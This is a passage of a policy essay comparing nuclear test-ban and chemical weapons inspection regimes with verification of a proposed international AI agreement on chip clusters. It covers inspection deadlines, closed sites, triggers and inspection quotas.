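A closed list of techniques assures the inspected state that inspectors will not use unfamiliar methods. For a data centre, the list might include counting chips, reading serial numbers, tracing network cables, measuring electricity use and examining logs. The list would need frequent updates. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely work by protocols from 1997.

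MIRI's draft partly allows for this. Its technical body can propose new procedures, but either great power can veto them. Urgent changes to the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of banned research can take effect immediately for 30 days. This provision doesn't cover inspection methods, although a new way of hiding chips could be just as urgent.

Instruments would cause more trouble under an AI agreement than they do under the test ban. A gravimeter measures little besides gravity, and the inspected state can compare its readings with those of its own instrument. If inspectors plug a device into a server, the state could reasonably worry that it copies more data than it displays. The inspectors, in turn, would worry that the state's computers were giving them false information. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides check the hardware of a data centre, then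 use it to run computations that reveal only the agreed information. This would help at declared sites, but it would work at a hidden site only if the state hiding it cooperated.

### Hours instead of weeks

An underground cavity stays where it is, so inspectors lose little when the test-ban treaty makes them wait to use gravity meters and active seismic surveys. In an AI inspection, the inspected state could remove the most important evidence before the first inspectors arrived.

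The violation could also be over by then. According to MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would take two years to reach its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The table applies the same speed per chip to larger clusters. These run somewhat less efficiently, so the times shown are minimums.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach the draft's limit |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years |
| 5,000 H100s | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours |
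| 100,000 H100s | Just under 3 hours |

According to the draft, intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same figure but caution that nobody has shown it to be the smallest detectable size. If it is, a slightly smaller cluster could escape detection and break the draft's limit in little more than a day. Test-ban inspectors may take nine days from the inspection request to make their first measurement, and up to 32 days to reach the continuation period.

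No inspection deadline can fix this for a limit set so low, but a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 12 days, so inspectors who got in within a day or two of an early warning could interrupt it. Even a late inspection could stop the next run by finding the chips. But as Daley argues, a system that detects a banned run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Daley wants chips to report on their use during training, with a rapid challenge process to back this up.

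The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. If 50 pairs of technicians each removed a server every 15 minutes, a state would need about 62 hours to empty the site. With 24 hours' notice, more than half the servers would still be there when the inspectors arrived. A site with 5,000 chips would be empty in just over three hours. An accused state that sat on the council would have more time, because the 24 hours start only when the council approves the inspection and the draft sets no deadline for that decision.

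Watching the exits would help more than shortening the deadline by a few hours. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking that no banned missiles left. They could weigh and scan vehicles without entering the factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check vehicles leaving a challenged site but exempts people and their private cars. MIRI's draft covers people too, which makes sense because a trained model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive that someone could carry out in a pocket.

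The guards at the gate would not notice if the operator sent the file over the internet, which would take under three minutes at 100 gigabits a second. An agreement could require the state to disconnect a challenged site from outside networks until inspectors arrive, but this would be expensive for an innocent company. If each chip rents for two dollars an hour, an idle day at a 100,000-chip data centre costs nearly $5 million. The test-ban treaty's rule that a state that makes an abusive accusation can be made to pay would be worth copying.

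An AI agreement could keep the two-stage structure but change what inspectors do in each stage. In the first stage, they would seal the exits, count the chips and install cameras, without looking at any data. In the second, they would examine logs and software, but only if they had found a reason to in the count. The state would still keep its most sensitive information private for longest, while the seals and cameras protected the evidence.

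### Closed sites

Under the test-ban treaty, a state can close sites of up to 4 square kilometres each to inspectors, because sensitive places such as military bases may have nothing to do with the explosion they are investigating. A data centre would easily fit inside one of these sites. The one in Norway's Lefdal mine has 120,000 square metres of floor, which would cover only 3 percent of the maximum area if it were all on one level. If an AI agreement copied the clause, a state could close the area around a data centre and restrict inspectors to the perimeter.

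States would probably reject an agreement that abolished closed sites. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips too, and MIRI's draft allows for less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities. Limiting closed sites by electricity use would suit AI better than limiting them by area. For example, a state could keep inspectors out of a base that uses 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 500 to 700 H100s, but would have to let them check the computers at a base that uses 100 megawatts. The state might hide a generator inside the closed base, so inspectors would also need to look for its exhaust and for cooling water.

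Daley thinks the conflict between access and secrecy could get worse as monitoring improves. Even a chip count shows how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis, and AI analysis can reveal more from records that looked harmless when inspectors collected them. States that fear this will share less, so their rivals will be less sure that they are complying and will ask for more access.

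Daley's remedy is "filterability", which lets the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept instead of trusting their discretion. The test-ban treaty does a simple version of this by limiting what a radiation detector may display. An equivalent for chips might report only whether a building contains more than the permitted number. According to Daley, researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but not against a hostile state across a whole agreement.

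### What the chips were computing

Test-ban inspectors can tell from radioactive xenon and argon that an explosion was nuclear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. There is no equivalent test for whether an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors would learn even less from finding an underground hall or a humming building, because the same chips can train a banned model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather.

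MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by banning undeclared clusters regardless of what they compute. The test-ban treaty has no similar ban on preparing for a test. Under the draft, inspectors who found 5,000 H100s in an undeclared mine would prove a violation by counting the chips. But if the state had already removed them, the empty halls would not break the draft's rules. An agreement could close this gap by requiring states to declare any building with enough power and cooling for a large cluster.

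Declared sites are harder, since the chips are there legally and inspectors need to know how the operator uses them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report, visiting inspectors could use current technology to count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspections as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

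Inspectors could check a data centre's computations by having it log what its chips do, then rerunning a sample of the logged work on hardware they trust. They could also look at electricity use and at network traffic, since large training runs need fast connections between chips. MIRI warns that it is difficult to make such indirect signs reliable when an operator is trying to cheat. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort.

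Until then, under MIRI's draft, if inspectors cannot tell what a declared cluster is doing, the operator must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This crude fallback is easy to verify but would shut down a lot of lawful business, so governments would accept it only if they were very worried.

### Three inspections or seven

The American and Soviet governments argued over a similar trade-off in early 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides discussed inspecting suspicious events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley notes that disagreements about procedures and wording were also obstacles.

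Suppose seismologists recorded 100 tremors in a year that they could not identify, and five of those tremors were secret nuclear tests. Inspectors who investigated three of the tremors at random would have a 14 percent chance of catching at least one test. With seven inspections, the chance would be 31 percent. The increase is large, but the science does not show that 31 percent is enough and 14 percent is not. Daley describes the choice of three or seven inspections as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

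The test-ban treaty of 1996 has no yearly quota and relies on a vote to prevent excessive requests. MIRI's draft goes back to a quota, with 20 inspections. If intelligence agencies had a list of 1,000 suspicious buildings in a country and one building held all the hidden chips, 20 random inspections would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If the state had divided the chips among 20 of those buildings, the chance of finding at least one would be about a third. Spreading out the chips makes each site harder to detect from outside but gives inspectors more chances to find one. In practice, inspectors would start with the most likely buildings, so the quality of the list matters more than whether the quota is 15 or 25.

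### Who may start an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, provides the strongest evidence that a legal right to inspect may not be enough. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Getting an inspection this way is much easier than winning 30 votes under the test-ban treaty, yet no state has ever demanded one. After Syria joined in 2013, several governments accused it of keeping and using chemical weapons, but they worked through special investigations instead.

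Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not demand inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. Russia's support for Syria fits that explanation, but nobody has used the procedure against states without such a patron either. Accusers may also fear retaliation, the exposure of their sources, or an inspection that finds nothing and appears to clear the accused. The right may still deter some cheating, since a violator cannot be sure that nobody will ever use it, although that uncertainty must have shrunk after almost 30 years without a request.

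This record supports automatic triggers. If unexplained electricity use or missing chips started an inspection, no government would have to risk a quarrel with a great power by requesting one, and inspectors could set out without waiting for diplomats to finish lobbying. The accused country would also find it harder to call the inspection a political attack.

The case for a vote is that data can be wrong and inspections can do harm. A network that watched 10,000 large electricity users and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each year would produce 100 false alarms, many of them at smelters or cryptocurrency mines. That is five times the yearly quota in MIRI's draft. If each alarm led to an inspection, foreign inspectors would see the equipment of companies that had been wrongly flagged. A rival could also plant false data to trigger an inspection. With a vote, governments would have to judge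 whether the evidence was good enough, and a state that refuses an inspection approved by 30 governments looks worse than one that ignores an alarm.

A cheat can also learn the threshold for an automatic trigger and stay below it, which is the weakness American negotiators saw in relying on the test-ban network alone. A secret data centre with its own power supply and unregistered chips might never trigger anything. States would still need a way to make accusations, and the plan by Andersson Sundén and colleagues still lets them request inspections.

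An automatic trigger does not guarantee that inspectors will get access. In 1992, IAEA inspectors in North Korea found that their samples did not match what the government had declared about its plutonium. The agency requested a special inspection of two sites in February 1993, based partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Despite the technical evidence, access depended on political pressure.

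A mixture looks more workable than either extreme. Routine visits to declared sites would need no accusation. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, most of them routine. For undeclared sites, an anomaly could automatically require the state to explain it within 48 hours, the test-ban treaty's limit for answering another state's question. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, an inspection would follow unless a large majority voted to stop it, and the accused state would have no vote. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and that negotiation could become as political as the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

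### Practising before there is a treaty

Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can begin before governments agree on a treaty, but thinks AI is moving too fast for such a slow process. Daley proposes short rounds of tests with laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies. These could start unofficially, and would measure what each method detects, how quickly, and how much confidential information it reveals.

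Organisers of an AI exercise could hide real chips, whereas the CTBTO had to imitate a nuclear explosion with buried pipes and added gas. MIRI's draft puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, a small fraction of what the 2014 exercise in Jordan cost. One team could install the chips in a mine or an ordinary warehouse, and a second team, which did not know where they were, could then search for them under the rights and deadlines of a draft treaty. The organisers could repeat the search with 12, 24 and 72 hours' notice to see how much the hiding team managed to remove each time.

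Good inspectors would be hard to keep under an AI agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who becomes good at finding hidden clusters could expect a job offer from the AI companies that run declared clusters.
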